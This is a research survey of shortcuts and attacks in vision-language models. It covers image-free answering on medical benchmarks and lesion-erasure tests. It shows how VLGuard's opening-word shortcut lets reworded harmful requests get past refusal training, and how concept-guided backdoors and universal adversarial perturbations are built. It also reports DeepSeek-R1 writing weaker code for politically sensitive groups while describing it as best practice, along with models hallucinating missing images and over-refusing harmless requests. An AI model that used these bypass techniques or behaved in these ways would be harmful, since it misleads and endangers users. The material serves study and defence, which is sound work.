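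Ye and colleagues separated perception from reasoning. In their system, VISTA, a language model without access to the image sends simple questions to a vision-language model, such as how many people are in the picture, and infers the answer from the replies. The vision-language model rejects any question that calls for interpretation. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 53.8% on shuffled SpuriVerse questions and from 75.3% to 76.4% on everyday questions from the benchmark SEED-Bench. When the researchers allowed interpretive questions, the SpuriVerse score fell by 2.4 points and the SEED-Bench score rose by 0.9. There seems to be a trade-off, but it is far smaller than 14 points, so narrow training data probably caused most of the loss in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

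### Medical questions without their images

Sometimes the wording of a question is enough to suggest the answer, and the simplest test for this is to remove the picture. Text also dominated images in *BackdoorVLM*, where a trigger word usually made the visual trigger unnecessary.

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models on medical questions from the journals NEJM and JAMA with and without the images. Without images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the NEJM questions and from 86.6% to 82.9% on the JAMA ones. High accuracy without images isn't necessarily a flaw, because a case description can contain enough information for a diagnosis. The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians judged impossible to answer without the image. GPT-5 still got 37.7% of them right, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4o got 3.4% right because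 it usually refused to answer, which is the better response when the image is missing.

Without images, most of GPT-5's advantage over guessing seems to have come from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its accuracy without images fell to 20%, the same as guessing. With images, its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out. GPT-5 could have produced this pattern by memorising the questions or by learning which diagnoses tend to appear together.

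*Mirage*, by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), examined what models write when a user refers to an image but none is attached. On 200 such questions, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With instructions common in benchmark testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from missing medical images, it named diseases much more often than it reported a normal result. A failed upload could therefore produce an alarming diagnosis without an error message.

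Four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without images. This figure exaggerates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. VQA-RAD, one of the six, has yes-or-no answers, so a model that scored 75% with images could keep two-thirds of that score by answering at random.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without its image. This eliminated about three-quarters of each of three benchmarks, but luck again accounts for a large part. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one of them is right with probability

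$$1-0.75^3 \approx 58\%$$

Filtering MicroVQA, a microscopy test with five options per question, lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy with images from 61.5% to 15.4%. This is below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because most of the remaining questions have wording that points to a wrong answer. The filtered score therefore understates how well a model uses images.

Their clearest evidence against a benchmark came from a small language model they trained on ReXVQA's chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it outperformed all leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions evidently contain clues that have nothing to do with X-rays. But the small model had trained on this benchmark's questions, so its success does not show that the leading models use the same clues.

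Benchmarks vary a lot in how much they depend on images. In *OpenMedReason* (2026), a blank image cut accuracy by roughly 25% for all five models tested. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) used 60 Italian exam questions chosen because they require the image. With a blank image, GPT-4o's accuracy dropped by more than 25%, while three other models' accuracy dropped by less than 10%, according to a summary in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026).

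A small drop in accuracy can also hide larger effects. If the image corrects 15% of a model's answers and spoils 10%, overall accuracy changes by only 5 points, although the image affected a quarter of the answers. *JMed48k* (2026), which tested models on 2,579 Japanese licensing questions, therefore separately counts the questions a model gets right only with the image and those it gets right only without it.

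### Swapping X-rays and erasing lesions

A model may detect that an image is missing and still make little use of one that is present. To test this, Gu and colleagues kept the text of 40 medical questions the same but replaced the images with ones that fit a different answer option. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the original images to 51.7% with the replacements, for which the correct answer had changed. The new images may have been harder to interpret, so failure to use the images may not explain the whole drop.

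Lotfinia and colleagues added a control. They asked eight open-weight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then swapped in another patient's X-ray that either had the same label for the finding in question or the opposite one. Among the answers that were originally correct, let $f$ be the share that changes after an opposite-label swap, and $g$ the share that changes after a same-label swap. The difference $f-g$ measures how closely the answers follow the finding itself. For Qwen3-VL-32B it was

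$$48.4\% - 25.7\% = 22.7\%$$

so the model did use the X-ray, but it kept about half of its correct answers when they should have changed. The medical model LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to everything, and its difference was zero. A classifier that used only the image reached 41.8%.

A language model that received no images got 55.3% of all questions right, a higher score than two of the multimodal models. Always answering no would have scored 52.0%, so the language model's lead mostly reflects how weak those two models were. On a subset where every finding was present, the same language model scored 91.8% because it answered yes to nearly everything. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%.

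In November 2026, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine current commercial models from the GPT-6, Claude 5 and Gemini families. They erased a lesion, such as a polyp or tumour, by having software fill in the area with plausible tissue, and asked whether the finding was present. As a control, they made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the image and left the lesion alone. Their main measure is

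$$\text{gap} = P(\text{denied} \mid \text{lesion erased}) - P(\text{denied} \mid \text{control edit})$$

where "denied" means that the model answers "absent" or refers the case to someone else. The gap is 1 for a model that always responds correctly, and zero for one that gives a fixed answer or reacts only to signs of editing.

The nine models still reported 41% to 62% of the erased lesions, and their gaps ranged from 0.27 to 0.47. But when the image was plain grey, none reported a finding. They asked for a better image instead, which the instructions allowed.

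The erasures were imperfect, which inflates the main figures. Specialists checked 36 of them and still saw the finding in 16. On the 20 they accepted as free of it, the nine models reported the finding 43.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 31.7% to 56.1%). Some questions also asked only whether there was any abnormality, so a different abnormality could have made "yes" correct. In colonoscopy images, the models reported 52% of erased polyps when the question was general and 27% when it named polyps.

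Gurram and colleagues then trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on erased, control-edited and lesion-free images. It reported only 9.6% of erased lesions and was correct on 84.9% of images with lesions, about as many as the commercial models. But it did no better than its base model on unedited pairs of colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, so the training on edited images evidently did not carry over to natural ones. A later version, also trained on unedited images, did much better on such pairs from a new hospital, with a gap of 0.61.

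*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to decline questions that its image could not support. The training worked best on the easiest cases. Afterwards, the model wrongly answered only 0.8% of questions paired with blank images, but 36% of those paired with an unsuitable image from the same domain as the question. A benchmark that tests only blank images would miss most of these errors.

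### How safety training creates a shortcut

Chen and colleagues studied safety fine-tuning, which teaches an image chat model to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless ones paired with normal answers. In principle, the model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by their content.

VLGuard, a widely used safety training dataset, lets models learn a shortcut instead of recognising harm. More than 80% of its harmless requests start with the same common word. Certain other opening words are typical of harmful requests, and one of these never occurs in a harmless request. A model can therefore often predict from the first word whether to refuse, which lowers the training loss as much as recognising harm does. This works like a backdoor, except that the trigger got into the data by accident.

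A harmful request can get past such training if it is worded like the harmless examples. The same shortcut makes models refuse harmless requests worded like the harmful ones. The table shows results on VLGuard for LLaVA-1.5-7B and three fine-tuned versions.

| Version | Harmful requests answered: original wording | Harmful requests answered: reworded | Harmless requests refused: original wording | Harmless requests refused: reworded |
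|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning with NPO | 2.5% | 12.9% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

The usual safety test would favour the model trained to refuse, because it answered almost none of the harmful requests in their original wording. But when Chen and colleagues reworded each request three ways and counted a success if any rewording worked, the model answered more than half. With a single rewording the rate was 24.7%, still a hundred times higher than with the original wording.

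Rewording alone does not explain the failure, because paraphrases without the telltale opening word remained ineffective. Masking the single word typical of harmless requests also made the model much more likely to refuse a harmful request, while masking the word typical of harmful requests made it less likely to refuse a harmless one.

Ordinary users can run into the problem without rewording their requests. On SPA-VL, a different safety dataset, the model trained to refuse rejected 68.7% of unmodified harmless requests, while the model without safety fine-tuning rejected 14.7%.

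### Unlearning as an alternative

Unlearning trains a model to lose a behaviour or piece of knowledge while keeping its other abilities. Chen and colleagues adapted two unlearning methods from language models. Neither needs refusals as the correct answers to harmful requests, so the unlearning objective has no refusal label that a request's opening word could predict.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal features. If $M(x)$ is the vector that a middle layer produces for a harmful example $x$, training minimises

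$$\lVert M(x) - c\,v \rVert^2$$

where $v$ is a random vector and $c$ sets its size. This pushes the features of harmful examples towards noise, leaving later layers with little to build a useful answer from. NPO, or negative preference optimisation, instead lowers the probability $p$ that the model gives to harmful examples, relative to its original value $p_0$:

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\ln\left(1+\left(\frac{p}{p_0}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

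With $\beta=1$, this loss starts at 1.39 and drops to 0.19 once $p$ is a tenth of its original value. Lowering $p$ further then reduces the loss only slightly, which limits the damage to the rest of the model. Both methods also continue normal training on harmless examples.

On reworded requests, the unlearned models answered far fewer harmful ones and refused far fewer harmless ones than the model trained to refuse. With SPA-VL's original wording, they refused 17% to 18% of harmless requests, close to the original model's 14.7%. Unlearning slightly reduced general ability. Accuracy on VQAv2 fell from 78.5% to 77.3% with NPO and 77.0% with RMU. Results for a 13-billion-parameter model were similar.

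The RMU model still relied partly on the shortcut, since rewording raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.3% to 10.2%. One possible reason is that the harmless examples used to preserve its abilities still came from VLGuard and had the same imbalance in opening words.

The unlearned models also often give irrelevant answers to harmful requests instead of refusing them. The RMU model refused only 4.8% and gave an irrelevant answer to 94.0%, while the NPO model's responses were split about evenly between the two. An irrelevant answer is safe, but it doesn't tell the user that the model has declined. Such answers also complicate the comparison on harmless requests, where Chen and colleagues counted only refusals and so would have missed irrelevant answers to harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The VQAv2 scores make widespread damage unlikely, but they come from everyday photographs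 and may not reveal problems on those subjects. Unlearning clearly did better at avoiding this shortcut, but these tests don't settle whether it is a better safety method overall. They also covered only versions of LLaVA-1.5, which is old by current standards.

Researchers have since applied unlearning to visual shortcuts in newer models, including Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents PURGE, which sorts training images into a set to retain and a set to forget. In one version, the retained images show only the object, and the others show only the background where it usually appears. When asked whether the object is present, the model is trained to keep answering "yes" for the first set and to become less likely to do so for the second. With PURGE, models wrongly reported fewer objects, and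 in most tests their overall performance stayed the same or improved. MedScope-4B's failure on unedited images is a reason for caution with any method that trains on masked or edited pictures. Another version of PURGE avoids this risk by using real photographs that contain the background cue but not the object.

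## Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1 when prompts name sensitive groups

Chen and colleagues could trace the wording shortcut in VLGuard because they had the training data. Many developers release only a model's weights, so outsiders have to look for such associations in its answers. The security company CrowdStrike did this with DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China but irrelevant to the programming task. The reported effect is modest, and a later attempt to reproduce it failed. The case also makes it harder to say how a planted trigger differs from an association a model learned by accident.

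### Fifty tasks in 121 settings

CrowdStrike ran the full 671-billion-parameter model directly, rather than through DeepSeek's app or paid service, because those might add filters. It wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, including databases, web development and cryptography. The system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's request, described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike then added up to two phrases to this prompt. One named a customer or setting, such as a cybersecurity company, and the other named a place or group, such as Taiwan or the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

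The prompts covered 121 settings, including one with no added phrase. R1 answered each of the 50 tasks five times per setting, for a total of 30,250 responses. An AI judge scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time with no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, or in relative terms

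$$\frac{27.2-19}{19} \approx 43\%$$

CrowdStrike rounds this to "almost 50%". In absolute terms, it means about one more vulnerable response in every twelve.

When asked for payment code for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 wrote invalid PHP with hard-coded passwords or keys, yet described it as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked for a website for a Uyghur community, and R1 built a working site with an administrator's panel that anyone could open without logging in. Every repetition had severe flaws, whereas sites for a football fan club had milder ones.

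R1 also refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the task in detail in its reasoning, then declined in a single sentence. CrowdStrike added no filter to the raw model, so the refusals must come from its weights.

### Chance, selection and the AI judge

The figure of 27.2% corresponds to exactly 68 of the 250 responses in one setting. If the baseline also comes from 250 responses, the standard error of the difference is

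$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250}+\frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 1 to 16 percentage points. The interval is approximate because the 250 responses are repeated answers to the same 50 tasks.

CrowdStrike could also compare 120 settings with the baseline. If none of the added phrases had an effect, about six settings would still pass a significance test at the usual 5% level. CrowdStrike found several significant differences and names the Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet among the phrases that made code less secure. It doesn't say how many differences were significant or mention a correction for testing so many settings. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects cherry-picking because the only rate CrowdStrike gives is for one very specific scenario.

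CrowdStrike could probably answer this from the data it already has. Its list of phrases fits a design in which 13 named organisations appeared alone and 12 other contexts each appeared with nine political phrases, counting "none" as an option in both lists (13 + 12 × 9 = 121). That design would give 3,000 responses for each political phrase, enough to measure a rate near 20% to within about 1.5 points. Averages for each political phrase, such as those naming Tibet or Taiwan, would be much better evidence than the single figure for Tibetan control systems.

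The AI judge agreed with a human 91% of the time on whether code was vulnerable, but the human scored only 85 responses, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 95%. Random errors by the judge would not create a false effect, though. If the judge catches a share $s$ of vulnerable code and wrongly flags a share $f$ of secure code, a true difference $\Delta$ between two settings appears as

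$$(s-f)\,\Delta$$

If $s = 0.90$ and $f = 0.08$, for example, a measured gap of 8.2 points would mean a true gap of 10. Errors that depend on the setting are a more serious problem. For example, the name of a group can appear in the code itself, such as in a website's title, and the judge may have its own political associations. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it hid such words from the judge.

CrowdStrike also sells security products and benefits from attention to new threats. But it published its full list of trigger phrases, and it says they make R1's code less secure on average, not every time.

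### A failed replication and some related results

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz and a colleague tried four ways to reproduce the effect. They first followed CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers and a control, using 20 tasks and five answers to each. Then they had the AI judge answer yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. They also tested whether the triggers made R1 worse at programming generally. Finally, they ran 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a public test that finds flaws with a code scanner instead of an AI judge. They saw no noticeable difference in any test.

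The first test was too small to provide strong evidence. With 100 responses per setting, a real rise from 19% to 27.2% would be statistically significant only about 28% of the time. The judge also rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without a trigger, far above CrowdStrike's 19% baseline, so there was little room for a rise. The CyberSecEval test is stronger. If it used 282 responses per setting and had a baseline similar to CrowdStrike's, it would have detected such a rise about 64% of the time. The replication therefore makes a large, general effect unlikely but can't rule out one of the size CrowdStrike reported. Detecting an effect of that size 80% of the time would take about 410 responses per setting, more than CrowdStrike collected.

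Irrelevant details about a user can affect code from Western models too. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) generated more than 35,000 programs with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, describing the user's nationality, gender and experience in 18 ways. These descriptions lowered Gemini's average score for correct programs by 1.54 points and raised GPT-OSS's by 3.4 to 5.7. Security flaws showed no systematic pattern. However, the tasks were programming puzzles, which seldom involve passwords or databases, so the models had few chances to make the mistakes that CrowdStrike counted.

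In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen published *What's in America's Code?*, a related comparison of four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the models were told the code was for a US government agency, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores of two other Chinese models rose by 20% and 5%, Kimi K2.5's did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

This supports the idea that the named customer can affect security, but it doesn't replicate CrowdStrike's finding. CrowdStrike also tested the phrases "based in the USA" and "for a government organization", but mentions no effect for either. Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, and it attributes the shortfall to refusals. If a model refuses different tasks for different customers, the remaining tasks may not be comparable. Booz Allen is a US defence contractor and recommends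 banning Chinese models from government work.

Refusals are better documented than insecure code. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a DeepSeek model explicitly refused 90.3% of English prompts about China and 11.1% of those about other countries. But the rate depends heavily on the task. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Booz Allen found refusal rates of 80% for MiniMax M2.5 and 8% for DeepSeek V4-Pro on mock US government projects involving subjects sensitive in China. These averages contradict the statement in Booz Allen's appendix that every Chinese model always refused the China version of a task.

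### An unintended association

CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to establish the cause, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike's hypothesis is that training R1 to comply could have taught it to associate the Falun Gong or Uyghurs with something bad. This may affect its work on unrelated tasks. CrowdStrike suggests that this could be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely.

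A rival explanation is that R1's tendency to refuse is sometimes not quite strong enough to produce a refusal, but still leaves the task half-finished. One of Booz Allen's examples fits this explanation. MiniMax M2.5's reasoning included whether its rules forbade a military request, and the model then complied with unusually poor code that tried to load six nonexistent software packages.

CrowdStrike's data could help test the hypothesis, because its prompts included the phrase "run by the Islamic State". If any strongly negative association lowers code quality, that phrase should do so, probably in Western models as well. If only subjects sensitive in China have an effect, and only in Chinese models, political training is the more likely cause. DeepSeek could compare checkpoints from before and after that training. Outside researchers could train a clean model to give politically approved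 answers, using no programming examples, and see whether its code gets worse when prompts name the same groups.

*Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) describes a test by the company Hirundo of whether removing a model's political training also removes the gap. Hirundo had a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder build the same small web service 190 times for each named customer, then attacked the running services with ready-made exploits. Services for a US defence contractor were 19% more likely, in relative terms, to be hackable than those for a Chinese one. Telling the model to write secure code did not close the gap between the US contractor and a neutral customer. Hirundo then used unlearning to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and the gaps disappeared.

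Hirundo's result points to political training as the cause, and working exploits are better evidence than an AI judge's scores. But the result rests on one programming task and a different model from CrowdStrike's, and Hirundo sells the unlearning treatment. Unlearning also changes a model in other ways, so a useful control would be to unlearn something unrelated to politics and check that the gap remains. The result also can't separate CrowdStrike's explanation from the half-finished refusal, because removing political training should remove both.

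### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

Confirming the effect would not establish whether someone had planted it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without assumptions about the data or the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor trigger from a natural feature.

In one ImageNet experiment, they illustrated this by pasting computer-generated hats onto some of the training pictures of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. The trained model then tended to classify other things as cats when they had hats on. The hats were a planted trigger, but every label was correct, as in the label-consistent attack on CLIP that was harder for Huang and colleagues' filter to detect. The same dataset could have arisen without an attack if many cat owners had photographed their pets in hats, and a detector would have to give the same result in both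 cases because the data would be identical.

An attacker doesn't always need to change the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues found that adding a tennis ball to a photograph could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the photograph "tennis ball", whatever else it showed. Earlier researchers had found that deer antlers worked similarly on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes.

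Every defence therefore relies on some assumption that an attacker can try to break. Huang and colleagues' filter relies on poisoned images lying apart from clean ones in the embedding space, so BadCLIP++ moved its triggered images towards real pictures of the target. Other defences rely on the trigger being small, which fails when the trigger is a hat, or on the poisoned examples not improving accuracy on clean ones, which can fail when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled.

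Detection may still be possible despite this argument, because defenders usually know something about their data, for example that a string of ten unusual punctuation marks rarely occurs in ordinary prose. Such knowledge helps much less when the trigger is the name of a real place or group.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own: that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by how much one more example changes the model. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average score on examples with a feature when the training set contains exactly $k$ others with that feature. The strength is

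$$s(k) = g(k+1)-g(k)$$

For a backdoor with $p$ poisoned examples, these steps add up to the attack's total effect:

$$s(0)+s(1)+\dots+s(p-1) = g(p)-g(0)$$

A successful attack produces a large total change in probability, so at least some of the steps must be large. Suppose 500 poisoned images raise the probability of the attacker's answer from 0% to 90%. Each image adds 0.18 percentage points on average. If a natural feature also appears in 500 images but raises the probability of the right answer from 60% to 70%, each image adds only 0.02 points. A natural feature stronger than the trigger would make a better backdoor, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the planted trigger first.

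To estimate these strengths, the researchers trained 100,000 small models on CIFAR-10, each on a random half of the data, and measured how including each training image affected the answers on every other image. They then searched for groups of images that strongly reinforced one another, removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in such groups, and trained a new model. The table shows accuracy on images with the trigger for four of their eight attacks. Inverse self-paced learning is an earlier defence that assumes poisoned examples do not help the model on clean ones.

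| Attack | Poisoned share | No defence | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed | 1.5% | 19.9% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Labels changed | 5% | 10.7% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| Labels kept | 5% | 41.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Labels kept, simpler version | 10% | 52.1% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The new method worked against all eight attacks, with at least 83% accuracy on triggered images. The older method did slightly better on six attacks but worse on the other two. The new method reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

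The assumption failed at first in one case because the attacker had poisoned so many images that half of them were enough for the full effect. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training each model on 30% of the data instead of half fixed this, but the researchers knew which images were poisoned, which a defender would not. Training 100,000 models is also infeasible at the scale of a foundation model.

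The assumption does not depend on who created the feature, so a search for the strongest feature might well flag the 798 birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions, which apparently nobody planted. Such a search is useful to a developer who wants to remove anything an attacker could exploit, but it can't prove an attack.

The effect in R1 is weak compared with many of the backdoors planted in earlier experiments. It changed the outcome in about one response in twelve, while those backdoors succeeded more than 90% of the time. A search for the strongest feature would probably miss this effect, even if DeepSeek published its training data.

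### Ordinary objects as planted triggers

Attackers can choose a trigger that looks like a natural association. *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, a workshop paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a backdoor in image chat models that is triggered by a visual concept. The attack worked with both concrete and abstract concepts on photographs from Flickr, and it tended to succeed more often when the concept was more prominent in the picture. A spurious correlation would probably behave the same way.

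Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, explain how an attacker can build such a backdoor. A small classifier scores each training image from 0 to 1 for the presence of a concept, such as a surfboard. The attacker inserts a chosen phrase into the captions of images that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold poisons more of the data. After training, the model describes most pictures normally but adds the phrase when a picture contains a surfboard. Defences that clean up images don't remove the backdoor because the attack doesn't alter the images.

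A related attack by Shen and colleagues needs no examples of its target. For example, they removed every training example that mentioned a cat and attached an extra layer that represents the model's output as a set of named concepts. They then trained the model to suppress the concepts most closely linked to the word "cat", and removed the extra layer. The finished model misidentified cats as dogs or other animals, even though a search of its training data would find no mislabelled cats.

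Both attacks require control of the training process as well as the data, so the threat comes mainly from people who publish checkpoints. Someone who finds one of these models misnaming cats could easily mistake it for an ordinary error.

### Intent, secrecy and who can exploit the behaviour

Whether the trigger was planted or is a learned shortcut still affects how to respond. If a supplier planted a backdoor, customers have reason to distrust everything else it has released. If the behaviour arose by accident in training, the supplier may be willing to help fix it, and other models trained in a similar way may have the same problem. Uren reports that a US congressman took CrowdStrike's results as proof that the Chinese Communist Party will use any tool to undermine American security. The results don't support that, since CrowdStrike itself considers deliberate training unlikely and Booz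 Allen has no proof of intent either.

The kind of flaw gives some indication of whether it was deliberate. A saboteur would probably want working code with one inconspicuous weakness. R1's payment code for the Tibetan institution had several flaws, including one that stopped it from running, which looks more like generally poor work. But a careful saboteur could imitate poor work, so evidence of intent would have to come from training records or from the people involved.

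An attacker can choose a trigger that is almost impossible to guess, such as a random string or an invisible pattern. CrowdStrike, by contrast, found R1's triggers by testing political subjects that it expected to matter. A company can also test the words that its own prompts will contain, such as its name, its customers and the places where it operates. To detect an effect as weak as R1's, it would need hundreds of answers to prompts with and without those words.

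An attacker who plants a backdoor can also keep its trigger private, whereas anyone who finds a natural weakness can exploit it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) makes this distinction for backdoors that need a secret key. If the effect in R1 is real, its victims trigger it themselves whenever they tell the model whom they work for. An attacker would only have to look for flaws in software that Tibetan or Uyghur organisations had built with R1, without tampering with the model or the prompt.

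## Altered images that mislead models sharing an encoder

An adversarial perturbation, a small computed change to a picture, can mislead a vision-language model without any poisoned training data. Because many products use similar image encoders, a change computed on one public encoder can also work on others. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single faint pattern that, when added to ordinary pictures, caused an average relative drop of about three-quarters in the accuracy of nine CLIP-style models. Such patterns work less reliably on image chat models, where success depends on what the attacker wants the model to write.

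### Searching for a small change

An image file stores each pixel as three brightness values, for red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. Researchers often limit an adversarial perturbation by capping the change to each value. A common cap is 8/255, or about 3% of the brightness range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. X-Transfer allows 12/255, or 4.7%.

Within the cap, the attacker searches for the most damaging change. If $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder, $x$ the picture and $t$ the description that the attacker wants, the search is

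$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, g(t)\big) \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every value } i$$

The attacker calculates how each brightness value affects the similarity, moves every value slightly in the direction that raises it, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats. An attacker who will accept any wrong answer instead lowers the similarity between the embeddings of the altered and original images.

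Such faint changes work because there are so many of them. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 brightness values. If they all influenced the similarity equally, the effects of a computed perturbation would add up, while those of random noise of the same strength would mostly cancel out. The computed perturbation would then shift the similarity about $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ times as far as typical noise. The influences are actually unequal, and the calculation holds only for small changes, but it shows why a computed perturbation does far more harm than random noise.

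### Why a public encoder helps the attacker

This search requires the encoder's weights, which are public for many open models. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo-3B both use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 both use an encoder from the EVA-CLIP family. Someone who downloads the encoder can compute a perturbation without knowing anything about the language model connected to it.

Commercial developers usually keep their models' weights private, so attackers compute the image change on public encoders and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on a model they did not use to compute it. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, argue that image chat models may also inherit their encoders' weakness to such changes. Transfer requires different encoders to respond similarly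 to the same changes, which is plausible for encoders trained on overlapping web data.

### One pattern for every picture

Most adversarial perturbations work only on the picture the attacker computed them for. X-Transfer produces a universal perturbation, one fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any picture. Huang and colleagues computed it on pools of 16, 32 or 64 public encoders to make it work on unfamiliar models.

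Using a whole pool at every step would be slow, so each step used only 4, 8 or 16 encoders, depending on the size of the pool. The method picks those with the highest scores on

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of how well encoder $i$ has resisted the pattern, $n_i$ is how often the method has picked it, and $n$ is the total number of picks. The first term favours encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool, and the second favours those that the method has rarely tried.

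The nine test encoders were all outside the pools. Success here does not mean the share of pictures that get the attacker's answer. It is the relative loss of performance,

$$\frac{s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{altered}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

so a fall in accuracy from 70% to 28% counts as 60%. The table averages the results over the nine encoders.

| Source of the pattern | ImageNet | Eight image datasets | Choosing the right caption |
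|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 40.4% | 51.6% | 43.8% |
| One encoder | 31.2% | 48.4% | 42.3% |
| Pool of 16 | 56.0% | 69.2% | 63.7% |
| Pool of 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| Pool of 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% | 71.8% |

The variety of encoders seems to matter more than how the method picks them. With a pool of 16, random picks averaged 66.9%, only 2.3 points below the scoring rule and 18.5 points above a single encoder. The first doubling of the pool added 4.4 points, and the second added only 2.0.

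The largest pool included four smaller models trained on the same data as one test encoder, ViT-bigG/14, and a variant of another, EVA02-E/14. But no pool contained a model trained on OpenAI's private dataset, so the five OpenAI encoders were a fairer test of transfer. X-Transfer did better than the earlier methods on all nine test encoders.

The patterns' appearance suggests that the shared weakness comes partly from training data. Many of the patterns look to people like faint buildings with scraps of nonsense text. When Huang and colleagues used encoders trained on satellite and aerial photographs, the patterns looked like aerial views, even when the pictures used in the search were not aerial. But the encoders' labels did not match what people see in the patterns. When the building-like pattern was added to photographs in a collection of scenes, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 labelled 30.7% of them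 "cheese factory".

The attacker can also choose the description. Huang and colleagues tested ten target sentences, each time adding the sentence to the list of possible categories. With the largest pool, the encoders picked the target sentence for 57.2% of ImageNet pictures and for 80.4% on average across the eight datasets. The pattern then works much like a backdoor trigger, but the attacker doesn't have to poison any data.

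### From encoders to image chat models

Huang and colleagues next added the untargeted pattern to pictures for four image chat models. None of their encoders was in the pools. These are the relative losses with the pool of 64, where VizWiz is a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs:

| Model | Image encoder | Captions (MSCOCO) | Questions (OK-VQA) | Questions (VizWiz) |
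|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 64.1% | 53.7% | 67.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP | 28.6% | 17.6% | 4.0% |

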